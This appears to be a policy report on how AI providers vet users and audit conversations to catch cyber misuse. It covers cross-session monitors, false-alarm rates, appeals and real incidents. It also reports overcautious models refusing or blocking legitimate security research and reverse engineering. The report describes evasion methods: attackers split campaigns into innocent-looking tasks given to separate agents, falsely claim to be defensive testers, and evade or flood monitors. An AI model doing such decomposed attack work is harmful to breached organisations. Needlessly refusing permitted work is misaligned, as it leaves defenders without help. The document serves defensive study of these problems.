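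At a hundred to one, the time to detection for the slowest cases fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with clustering. The paper's claim of detection about 30% earlier is based on this drop. The clustering monitor also caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 68.3% for the standard one. Each miss counts as a very late detection, so part of the gain comes from catching campaigns that the standard monitor missed. The improvement for a campaign that both would have caught may be smaller than 30%.

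Legitimate users would rarely notice the extra work, because the delay for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of a standard monitor. The slow step, reading several conversations together, ran only on the remaining requests.

Six testers who had full knowledge of how the monitor worked spent two months trying to evade it, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighboring clusters and delay its detection, so Brown and colleagues had the monitor look at a set of related clusters. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore removes duplicates and gives the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

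Clustering also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, for the same reason that best-of-N attacks stand out. People trying to get past the safeguards reused variations of the same trick, even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. Clustering didn't stop everyone, because an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the tasks can still hide some of the evidence and complete part of the attack.

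### Tracking what one user accumulates

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a different design, which keeps a running inventory of the attack components the AI has given each user. Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it needs. Phishing, in which a fake message tricks people into giving up their passwords, might need a copied login page, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers, but not the user's requests, and adds any components it finds to the user's inventory. The monitor flags the user once the inventory contains a large enough fraction of the components of any one attack.

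For example, if a user gets a login page on Monday and an email template on Thursday, the inventory holds two of the three components. The count stays at two even if the user then gets ten more login pages or has a month of unrelated conversations. The flag is also easy for an analyst to check, because it identifies the attack and the components the user already has.

Isak and Dressman ignore the user's requests because people can easily lie about their purpose. Someone can call a copied login page a website migration, but the page collects passwords regardless. But a firm hired to test a client's staff with fake phishing emails would build up the same inventory as a criminal. Isak and Dressman suggest treating intent as a separate signal, which vetting could help supply.

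Splitting an attack into separate requests helped the attacker in tests of nine models on two kinds of harmful task. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the attacker put everything in one prompt, 26% when the requests came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each request went to a fresh session. An attack counted as successful if the attacker obtained at least half of the components on a checklist. The pattern did not hold for every model.

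They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its overall score implies that about 95% of its flags were correct. A third detector, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking across sessions at all. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more than the third detector.

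Magnet has a clearer advantage when an attacker floods the record with copies of a suspicious session to crowd out the rest. With 25 copies, the share of attacks caught by the 20-message detector fell from 59% to 43%. Magnet's share fell less, from 73% to 66%, because duplicates add nothing to its inventory. With fewer copies the results were erratic, and at 15 the 20-message detector did better. Isak and Dressman also expected benign sessions to dilute the evidence for the 20-message detector, but all three detectors held up about equally well.

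Magnet recognises only attacks that experts have listed, and it assumes that each attacker uses one user ID. A determined attacker could use an unlisted attack or several IDs. Isak and Dressman suggest grouping by payment details, devices or internet addresses instead of user ID, but they did not test this. Brown and colleagues' monitor matches content, so it does not assume one ID per attacker, but it sometimes groups strangers who ask similar things.

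### When auditing becomes blocking

Brown and colleagues' monitor uses stored conversations to determine whether the model should answer the next request, so it audits earlier requests and can block the new one. Like a single classifier, it could instead run overnight and flag conversations for an analyst to review. Auditing and blocking differ here only in when the system runs.

The timing of a review matters more as attacks speed up. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, Claude performed multiple operations per second at peak. At that speed, the 12 steps that clustering saved in the slowest cases would take a few seconds. A provider that reviewed its records overnight would lose that whole advantage, though it could still stop the next day's activity.

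A slower review gives an investigator time to question the customer, compare findings with another company or contact a suspected victim. A provider can use the same records for quick and slow reviews, with software making the quick decisions and people handling the cases that need more evidence.

### After the flag

The provider's next step depends on how sure it is that misuse occurred and how much harm it expects. If the evidence is ambiguous, it can ask the user for an explanation or suspend access while it investigates. It can also withdraw a vetted user's extra permissions and leave ordinary access in place. For clear violations, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

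Banned users can appeal at both companies. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the appeals. These figures cover bans of every kind. The 3% is a poor measure of how often the company bans people by mistake, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and the company judges its own decisions.

Systems that keep records from the provider change who follows up on suspected misuse. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff follow up on them. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's API key, but badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's system also alerts the customer, but it sends OpenAI the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which OpenAI can use to decide on enforcement. A customer who disagrees can share the relevant conversations.

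Banning an attacker does not undo a break-in, so someone must also warn the victim. Investigators then use what they learn to improve the classifiers, which makes other attackers who use the same methods easier to catch.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organizations' systems. The company concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

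The attackers had built a program that divided each operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate Claude agents. They also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Nobody had verified this, and Claude could not check it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

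Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but the cover story had already worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. The records also showed thousands of requests at peak, more than a human could have typed. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, a sign that the model was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Brown and colleagues use the case as their main example of misuse that became clear only after investigators pieced together separate sessions.

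Anthropic then investigated for ten days, using Claude to analyze the large volume of records. It banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting until it knew the full extent of the misuse. This limits the damage, but it can also warn the attackers that someone is watching. During the same period, the company notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November.

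The campaign did serious harm before Anthropic detected it. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude had collected passwords, moved between systems inside the victims' networks and taken data, which it sorted by its value to intelligence services. There were signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and closing a Claude account would not remove those teams from the networks. Anthropic did not say how long the group had been active before it noticed them.

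The safeguards on individual requests had let the tasks through, but auditing the records allowed Anthropic to find the accounts, trace the victims and tell them. The company then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Stolen keys in 2026

An audit may have only hours to catch misuse, as a more recent case shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operators whom the company suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. In one break-in, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

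The operators also stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain, and to keep working on a website for selling stolen payment cards. Their requests reached Anthropic under the name of a legitimate customer, who was paying for them. Vetting that customer more carefully would not have revealed the thieves, but a change in the account's activity might have.

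Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group, added measures to detect them if they returned, and contacted the authorities, industry partners and victims. Even a one-day review would have been too late to stop the three-hour break-in, but early enough to prevent most of the three weeks of attacks that resulted from the stolen key.

All the cyberattacks in that report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it attributes to those models' stronger safeguards. The 30-day retention rule covers only the Mythos class, so when a business has ZDR on the older models, Anthropic may still lack the stored conversations it would need to find similar campaigns.

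## Which safeguard wrongly stops more legitimate security work?

Auditing makes more mistakes than vetting, but a vetting mistake usually does more harm to an honest defender. A monitor that scans a million sessions can raise tens of thousands of false alarms, but a reviewer can dismiss most of them before users learn of them. A wrongly rejected applicant may go without access for months, and the provider will probably reject similar applicants for the same reason. Auditing can do more harm than vetting if a provider suspends accounts without careful review.

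### Why most alarms are false

Precision is the share of a safeguard's alarms or rejections that are correct. If a monitor flags 100 sessions and eight of them are attacks, its precision is 8%. Precision depends on both the quality of the monitor and the base rate, which is the share of users or sessions that are malicious. People tend to forget the base rate when they judge a test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

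Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

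The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of malicious cases the safeguard catches) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate cases it flags). When attacks are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so f has to be about as small as b for even half of the alarms to be correct.

Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection, or monitoring a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records come from an intruder. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only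 to about 58%. But if it still caught every intrusion and its false-alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

False alarms also lead to missed attacks, because people stop paying attention. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but he cited studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have completely stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

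When malicious sessions are rare, nearly all unflagged sessions are harmless, even if the monitor catches nothing. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, a provider whose monitor never flagged anything could truthfully report that 99.99% of its unflagged sessions were harmless, so such a figure is very weak evidence of how well a monitor works.

### Two invented examples

Outsiders don't know how many applicants or sessions are malicious, so the numbers in both of these examples are invented.

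Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 50 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the rest. The provider then correctly rejects 40 people and wrongly rejects 995, so 96% of the people it turns away are legitimate. Vetting still cuts the number of attackers who get in from 50 to ten, and the malicious share of users from one in 200 to about one in 900.

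In the second case, users run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The monitor catches 90% of the malicious sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It therefore produces 90 correct flags and 49,995 false alarms, so a reviewer has to check more than 550 flags, on average, to find each malicious session. A 5% rate is plausible, since Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor refused 4.3% of benign conversations in one test.

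| | Vetting | Auditing, 5% false alarms | Auditing, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 10,000 applicants | 1,000,000 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions |
| Malicious cases | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly stopped or flagged | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly stopped or flagged | 995 | 49,995 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 3.9% | 0.18% | 8.3% |

In the last column, the provider cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% without missing any more attacks, and about one flag in 12 is correct. By contrast, catching all 100 attacks while keeping the 5% false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.18% to 0.20%.

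The 995 wrongly rejected applicants and the 49,995 wrongly flagged sessions aren't directly comparable, because one person can run many sessions. Suppose 10,000 people ran 100 sessions each, and false alarms occurred at random. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, more than 99% of the legitimate users would get at least one false alarm. At 0.1%, about 950 of them would, which is close to the number of applicants that vetting wrongly rejects in the first example.

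But false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A monitor for cyberattacks will repeatedly flag the same penetration tester while ignoring accountants. Fewer people are therefore affected than the calculation suggests, but they are the people a program for defenders is supposed to help. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* argues that researchers should analyze false alarms as closely as correct ones. A provider could start by finding out which kinds of users its false alarms affect.

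### What happens between the flag and the penalty

A flag doesn't harm the user until the provider acts on it. If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag in the second example, the work takes about 835 hours at the 5% rate and 18 hours at the 0.1% rate. If the reviewer wrongly confirms one in every hundred false alarms, the provider would act against legitimate users about 500 times at the 5% rate and ten times at the 0.1% rate, compared with 995 false rejections in the vetting example. Without review, it would act against them 49,995 times at the 5% rate.

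A provider can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is wasteful when so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In a simple version, an AI provider would act only when two sessions in a row set off the monitor. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the monitor would still catch 81% of attackers who ran two malicious sessions. But a penetration tester's second session probably looks much like the first, so the errors would not be independent. Waiting would also give attackers more time.

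A flag on a vetted account is weaker evidence of misuse than the same flag on an unvetted one, because vetting has already removed some of the attackers. Suppose monitoring correctly flags 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the first example, about 8% of flagged users would be malicious without vetting, compared with only about 2% of flagged users who had passed vetting.

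### What each mistake costs

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can still use its general models and any lower tier they qualify for. Developers can review code and fix known flaws without any vetting. Penetration testers lose far more when they are rejected, because the general models refuse much of the work testers need them for.

How much a false rejection hurts a defender therefore depends on how strictly models block unvetted users in real time. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that it refused anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to Powered by AI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, named for the burden on security teams when a model they rely on blocks their work, advises them to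 measure how often models refuse them and to plan accordingly. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states a goal "for very few users to need to join" its vetting program. If general models worked well enough for most defenders, a false rejection would matter much less.

A false alarm may take only a minute of a reviewer's time, or it may lead to the loss of a user's account. In October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j was using OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer his own Samsung television, working out how its software functions from the finished product. On October 23, two days after publishing some of the work, he reported that OpenAI had closed his account for "Cyber Abuse". He also lost access to about $500 of credit. He said he had never used the service to make an exploit. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to 凤凰网's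 *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that OpenAI had warned or restricted several users who asked its coding tool to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. Anthropic's Claude Code refused some similar work. The users were doing things like removing advertising software from televisions and reviving devices their manufacturers had abandoned. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the company had no rule against reverse engineering and that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries".

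These cases show that a false alarm can be as disruptive as a false rejection, at least for a while. It can even be worse, because a banned user also loses ordinary access, while a rejected applicant only fails to gain extra access. But OpenAI could review what log4j had done and reverse its decision. A rejected applicant often has no such record, because the provider never let them do the work. Koebler also found users moving to open-weight models to avoid the restrictions, so for them the effects of a mistake may last even after the provider corrects it.

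### Who gets turned away or delayed

A monitor reacts to what a person does, but vetting criteria mostly concern characteristics that people share. One criterion can therefore exclude a whole group. In October 2026 Anthropic published five factors that affect eligibility for its Cyber Verification Program:

- the nature of the organization's work, since the program is for defense
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organization is and what it does
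- the legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organization to provide access
- who the work is ultimately for, with more caution toward organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- the tier that the organization wants

By December, Anthropic had replaced the list in its description of the program with much more detailed instructions about evidence. These help applicants prepare a file, but the description no longer explains why a well-documented applicant might still fail.

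The third factor affects applicants in certain countries, which Anthropic did not name. If the law where a security firm operates lets the government demand access to its systems, an honest firm with excellent controls may still be a risk, and nothing it submits would change the law. The provider's worry is reasonable, but the factor depends on what a government might force a firm to do, so it will also exclude firms whose governments never demand access.

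The fourth factor treats similar work differently depending on who does it. A government's own red team can apply for Red Team Access under the December rules with much the same evidence as a company's in-house team. But a private contractor that mainly tests systems for the military would face extra caution under the October factors, because its customers are more likely to repurpose the capabilities. The contractor's customer list alone does not show whether it is defending hospitals on a military base or helping an intelligence service break into foreign networks.

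Neither company lets individual researchers into the tiers that permit building exploits, however good their record is. Some could get around this at Anthropic by registering a company, publishing their next discovery under its name and using the CVE credit to apply for Red Team Access. The new company would still have to meet the tier's security requirements.

Small firms without a credential of that kind need older paperwork and more certified staff, as the online shop's six-person testing firm found. The burden is greatest for new firms, which can't meet a requirement to have been registered for a year, however skilled they are. A large company has a compliance department to collect the documents and may already have the certificates for other reasons.

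Approved defenders who use Claude through Google's or Microsoft's cloud also have to wait about five business days after approval to get the Mythos models. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing AI models, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic's program normally requires this review, so for now it is available on Bedrock only to organizations with an exemption from data retention. The missing audit step keeps out other Bedrock customers who might have passed vetting.

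### What researchers have experienced

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it approves or rejects. OpenAI's April target for the size of its program can't be used to work out how many people it turns away. Even with a rejection rate, calculating the precision of vetting would require knowing how many of the rejected applicants were malicious, which a provider seldom finds out because it never sees what they would have done with access.

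The available accounts come from individuals and vary a good deal. In late May, AppSec Santa (2026), an independent researcher's newsletter, described the first group in Anthropic's program as tiny. It listed three companies and the author's own application.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had verified him instantly. He then applied to OpenAI as an individual, for research unconnected with his job. He passed Persona's identity check, but he repeatedly got messages from OpenAI that it could not verify him or that his account was ineligible. A teammate got access after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected a software fault, perhaps triggered when he first applied as an organization by mistake.

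OpenAI may have had a good reason to reject the researcher that he didn't know or didn't mention in the thread. But he was already doing the same kind of work with a competitor's approval, and the error message included an invitation to try again. If a technical fault caused the rejection, it had nothing to do with the risk he posed. In invented examples, every rejection comes from somebody's judgment of the applicant, so they leave out mistakes of this sort.

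### Appeals

OpenAI's support staff told the researcher that they could not override or explain the result, and that the verification process "does not support retries or appeals". After he complained again, they continued the discussion privately through his support ticket.

Anthropic is more generous, but its program lets rejected applicants reapply after a week rather than appeal. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but does little for one whose complete evidence was misjudged by the reviewer, because it has nothing new to send. Some appeals do seem to exist for identity checks, since Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says staff can look up a person's verification records at Persona when they need to, for example to review an appeal.

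Users banned for misuse are better off than rejected applicants, at least formally, because both companies let them appeal. Rejected applicants need appeals more if vetting is as imprecise as in the invented example, where 96% of them were legitimate. Reviewing all 1,035 rejections again, at an hour each, would take about 26 working weeks. That is a lot of staff time, but the provider would correct more mistakes per hour than it would by re-examining users it had already investigated and banned.

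The companies are reluctant because explaining why an application failed would also help a malicious applicant prepare a better one, and unlimited attempts would let an attacker learn the criteria by trial and error. A provider could reduce this risk by telling applicants which category of requirement they failed, such as identity or evidence of work, without disclosing exactly how it weighs the evidence. It could also have a second person review disputed cases, which would tell the applicant only the result.

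### Who should decide?

Even a perfectly accurate vetting program would not settle who should set its standards. *Schneier on Security's Mythos and Cybersecurity* credits Anthropic with acting responsibly, but objects that a private company is deciding alone which critical systems get defended first. The company has limited staff and expertise, so it will overlook something. If the overlooked software runs a hospital, patients will suffer from a decision they had no say in.

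The same objection leads Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast to argue, in a paper from Aspen Digital, that individual organizations should not decide who gets early access to such models, "no matter how well meaning". They say that no single company knows what technology every sector depends on, so whole kinds of infrastructure may go unprotected. They add that when the criteria are unclear, excluded firms can't tell whether they were rejected because of risk, relevance or connections, while the firms that got in gain a commercial advantage.

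Anthropic's program somewhat supports the point about advantage. The members of Project Glasswing, whom the company chose before it published any tiers, did not need new approval to use current models under Specialized Access. A competitor that applies today must go through the joint review with the US government.

The Comcast authors base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. In the early years, researchers followed no consistent rules and companies often treated them as attackers. Shared rules gave researchers some legal protection and companies time to make repairs. For AI access, the authors want public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who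 defines the rules. They don't think this needs new licenses or heavy regulation.

Public criteria could still be strict. The proposed criteria would give priority to organizations whose disruption would endanger national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology makes them especially likely to find something useful. Comcast, which runs communications networks, would be a strong candidate. An independent researcher might have no better chance of access than now, but would know why.

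*Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for access tiers. Hurel is concerned about who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria", and how people can hold them accountable if they are denied access. She is as worried about governments as about companies. In the United States, a June executive order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before anyone else, with a classified threshold for which models qualify. Hurel contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand access to models are set out in published law.

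O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June only to a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI accepted this restriction but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

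The order against Anthropic two weeks earlier was much less selective. A rule that excludes all foreign nationals rejects every legitimate user among them, and Anthropic shut off the models for everybody, so the order also stopped American defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that researchers worried defenders in the United States could lose abilities their adversaries would go on using. Hurel adds that allied countries learned they could lose access to a leading model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or rely on open-weight ones. She also argues that a company negotiating alone with a government is easier to pressure than one that can point to a standard the whole industry has agreed on.

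OpenAI responded to the charge of gatekeeping in April by promising "clear, objective criteria and methods", including identity verification, and said it would automate the process over time instead of relying on manual decisions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

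Automation could make vetting faster, more consistent and less dependent on personal connections, but it can't make the criteria fair, because someone still has to choose them. Automated vetting can also fail, as it did in the forum thread, where support staff couldn't change an unexplained result.

OpenAI has been more selective than its stated aim suggests, at least for its strongest tools. In May it offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders "responsible for securing critical infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In September it limited the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Both choices may have had good safety reasons, but each required OpenAI to decide which users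 mattered most.

Independent accreditation would take part of that decision away from the providers. An outside body would assess a tester or firm against a published standard, and every provider would accept the result. Wybitul's proposal relied on credentials from outside the conversation for a similar reason, and Hurel wants trusted access to rest on frameworks that companies share and publish. Anthropic already accepts some accreditations as evidence, though it still makes the final decision itself. These include CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme for penetration testers, and the American FedRAMP scheme for firms that assess cloud services.

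Hurel concedes that standards bodies work slowly, and suggests agreeing on minimum rules and a common vocabulary first. Accreditation also costs money and tends to suit established firms, so it could still exclude small ones. A single accreditor's mistakes would also affect users at every company that relied on it. The researcher whom OpenAI's system turned away could keep using Claude because Anthropic had decided separately. If both companies had relied on the same accreditor, one faulty check could have shut him out of both. A shared system would therefore need a better appeal process than either company now offers rejected applicants.

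## What misuse does each safeguard miss?

Vetting misses attackers who have genuine documents and those who use someone else's account. Auditing misses attacks that look like ordinary work, attacks spread over many accounts, and attacks that finish before anyone reviews the records. Using both safeguards can close many of these gaps, but stolen credentials weaken both because the thief gets a customer's permissions and acts under the customer's name.

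### Borrowed identities

Even an identity check that works perfectly can admit the wrong person, because someone can verify an account with her own passport and face and then hand it to a stranger.

*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reported in November that sellers were advertising Claude accounts registered to Indonesians for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340). Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, which creates demand for accounts in foreigners' names. One person claimed on the Chinese social network RedNote to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometers from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass the identity check. Nobody has confirmed that he completed any deals, and the sellers did not guarantee the accounts against later bans. Most buyers probably want an ordinary assistant, but an attacker could use the same account.

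Forged documents may be less of a problem than borrowed ones. Antipov found forum users complaining about the quality of documents made with AI. The identity-checking company Persona analyzed more than 27 million selfies that its systems rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across many industries. That count leaves out the frauds Persona missed, which might include paid volunteers using real passports.

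The largest known networks of fraudulent accounts were instead used to collect Claude's answers as training data for other companies' models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. They got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

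This was not hacking, and it happened months before Anthropic introduced its current access tiers, so it is weak evidence of how well today's checks work. But a program that gives security researchers easier access will attract people who pretend to be security researchers. The routes fraudsters exploited most were educational accounts, startup programs and security research programs, and Anthropic tightened verification for all three.

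### Genuine companies and genuine skills

An attacker can pass a check on organizations by using a front company, but may not need one if a real company will do the work. In two of the propaganda operations Anthropic described in September 2026, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business. Such a firm has a genuine registration number, a real office and satisfied clients. A security firm could likewise test systems for some customers and break into systems for others, and its application would be accurate but incomplete.

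Evidence of skill has the same weakness. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, companies they were extorting had also paid them for responsibly reporting flaws. In another case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Hunan province, targeted about 50 organizations. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another, which a reviewer would see as a promising start to a career in the field.

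Insiders and approved users who later turn to misuse are harder to document. Anthropic's cyber case studies from December 2025 to August 2026 describe no approved defender who went on to attack someone. This is mildly encouraging, but few people had special access for most of that period. An insider's attack is also among the hardest to spot, because a penetration tester who attacks a company without permission uses the same tools and account as in authorized work.

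### Access without an application

When Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, it said that some of the misuse it had seen involved "theft or misappropriation of enterprise customers' credentials". Better vetting of applicants would not have stopped these attackers, because they never applied for access.

Criminals can resell stolen credentials or use them to run attacks at the customer's expense and in the customer's name. SecurityBrief reported Google's finding that average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026. The thief and the attacker are often different people. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes one group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

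Someone who steals a session token, which keeps a user logged in, can skip the login page, including any multi-factor check. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of working session tokens for large technology and AI companies. A hardware key makes it very difficult to log in as somebody else, but does not by itself protect a session that the real user has already opened.

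In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The attack traffic blended in with the key owners' own traffic, so it was recorded as coming from the provider's legitimate customers.

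Outsiders have also gained access to a restricted cyber model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that they were still using it regularly two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment.

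Anthropic had picked the organizations in Project Glasswing individually, which is about as selective as vetting can be, but unauthorized people still got in through a supplier. A monitor looking for cyberattacks would probably have missed them too, because their requests were apparently harmless and their only misuse was using the model without permission. To catch them, a provider has to check that the people using a model have permission, as well as look for dangerous requests.

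A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. None worked, although the attacker stole other companies' API keys. Restricting access can therefore keep out a determined attacker, but it depends on the security of every vendor and evaluator connected to the model.

### Misuse that the records don't reveal

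Even complete records may not look suspicious. The hacktivist used Claude to build a search engine for stolen personal data and filled it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers. Visitors could search by name for people associated with the targeted political movement. Much of the work was importing data, standardizing phone numbers, ranking search results and writing tests, all of which a programmer would also do for an online shop's customer database. The harm came from the data's origin and the search engine's purpose, which a reviewer could not learn from the ranking code alone.

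Stolen credentials pose a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually, so an auditor needs a record of the customer's usual behavior to detect the theft.

An auditor can also have all the relevant records without knowing that they belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) showed that monitors working only from request records cannot reliably stop a task divided among unlinkable accounts without refusing too many legitimate requests. Reliable identity linkage is therefore one of the remedies.

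Resale causes the opposite problem by combining many people's requests in one account. Kirk found a reseller of Claude access with nearly 900 active users. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were in this business, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. If an auditor treats a reseller's account as a single user, innocent questions from a few strangers may together look like an attack, and a real attacker's requests may go unnoticed among everyone else's. A passport check on the account would identify the reseller, or whoever lent the reseller a passport, but none of the customers.

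### When late discovery is too late

How long an auditor has before the harm becomes irreversible depends on what the attacker is after.

Auditing leaves very little time to prevent harm from a stolen database. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Even if the provider had closed the account the next morning, the hacktivist would still have had the data. The platform could repair its website, but it could not make the opinions private again, because anyone with a copy can make more and the victims can't replace their opinions as they would a password.

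Auditors have more time to respond when an attacker has found a flaw but not yet exploited it, because finding a flaw doesn't in itself harm the product's users. The Hunan group used Claude to study a major security product, the kind that companies install to detect intruders. The group found several previously unknown flaws and confirmed them in its own lab. If a provider discovers such research in its records, even weeks later, it can tell the manufacturer what the flaw is, and the records will contain much of what the manufacturer needs to fix it.

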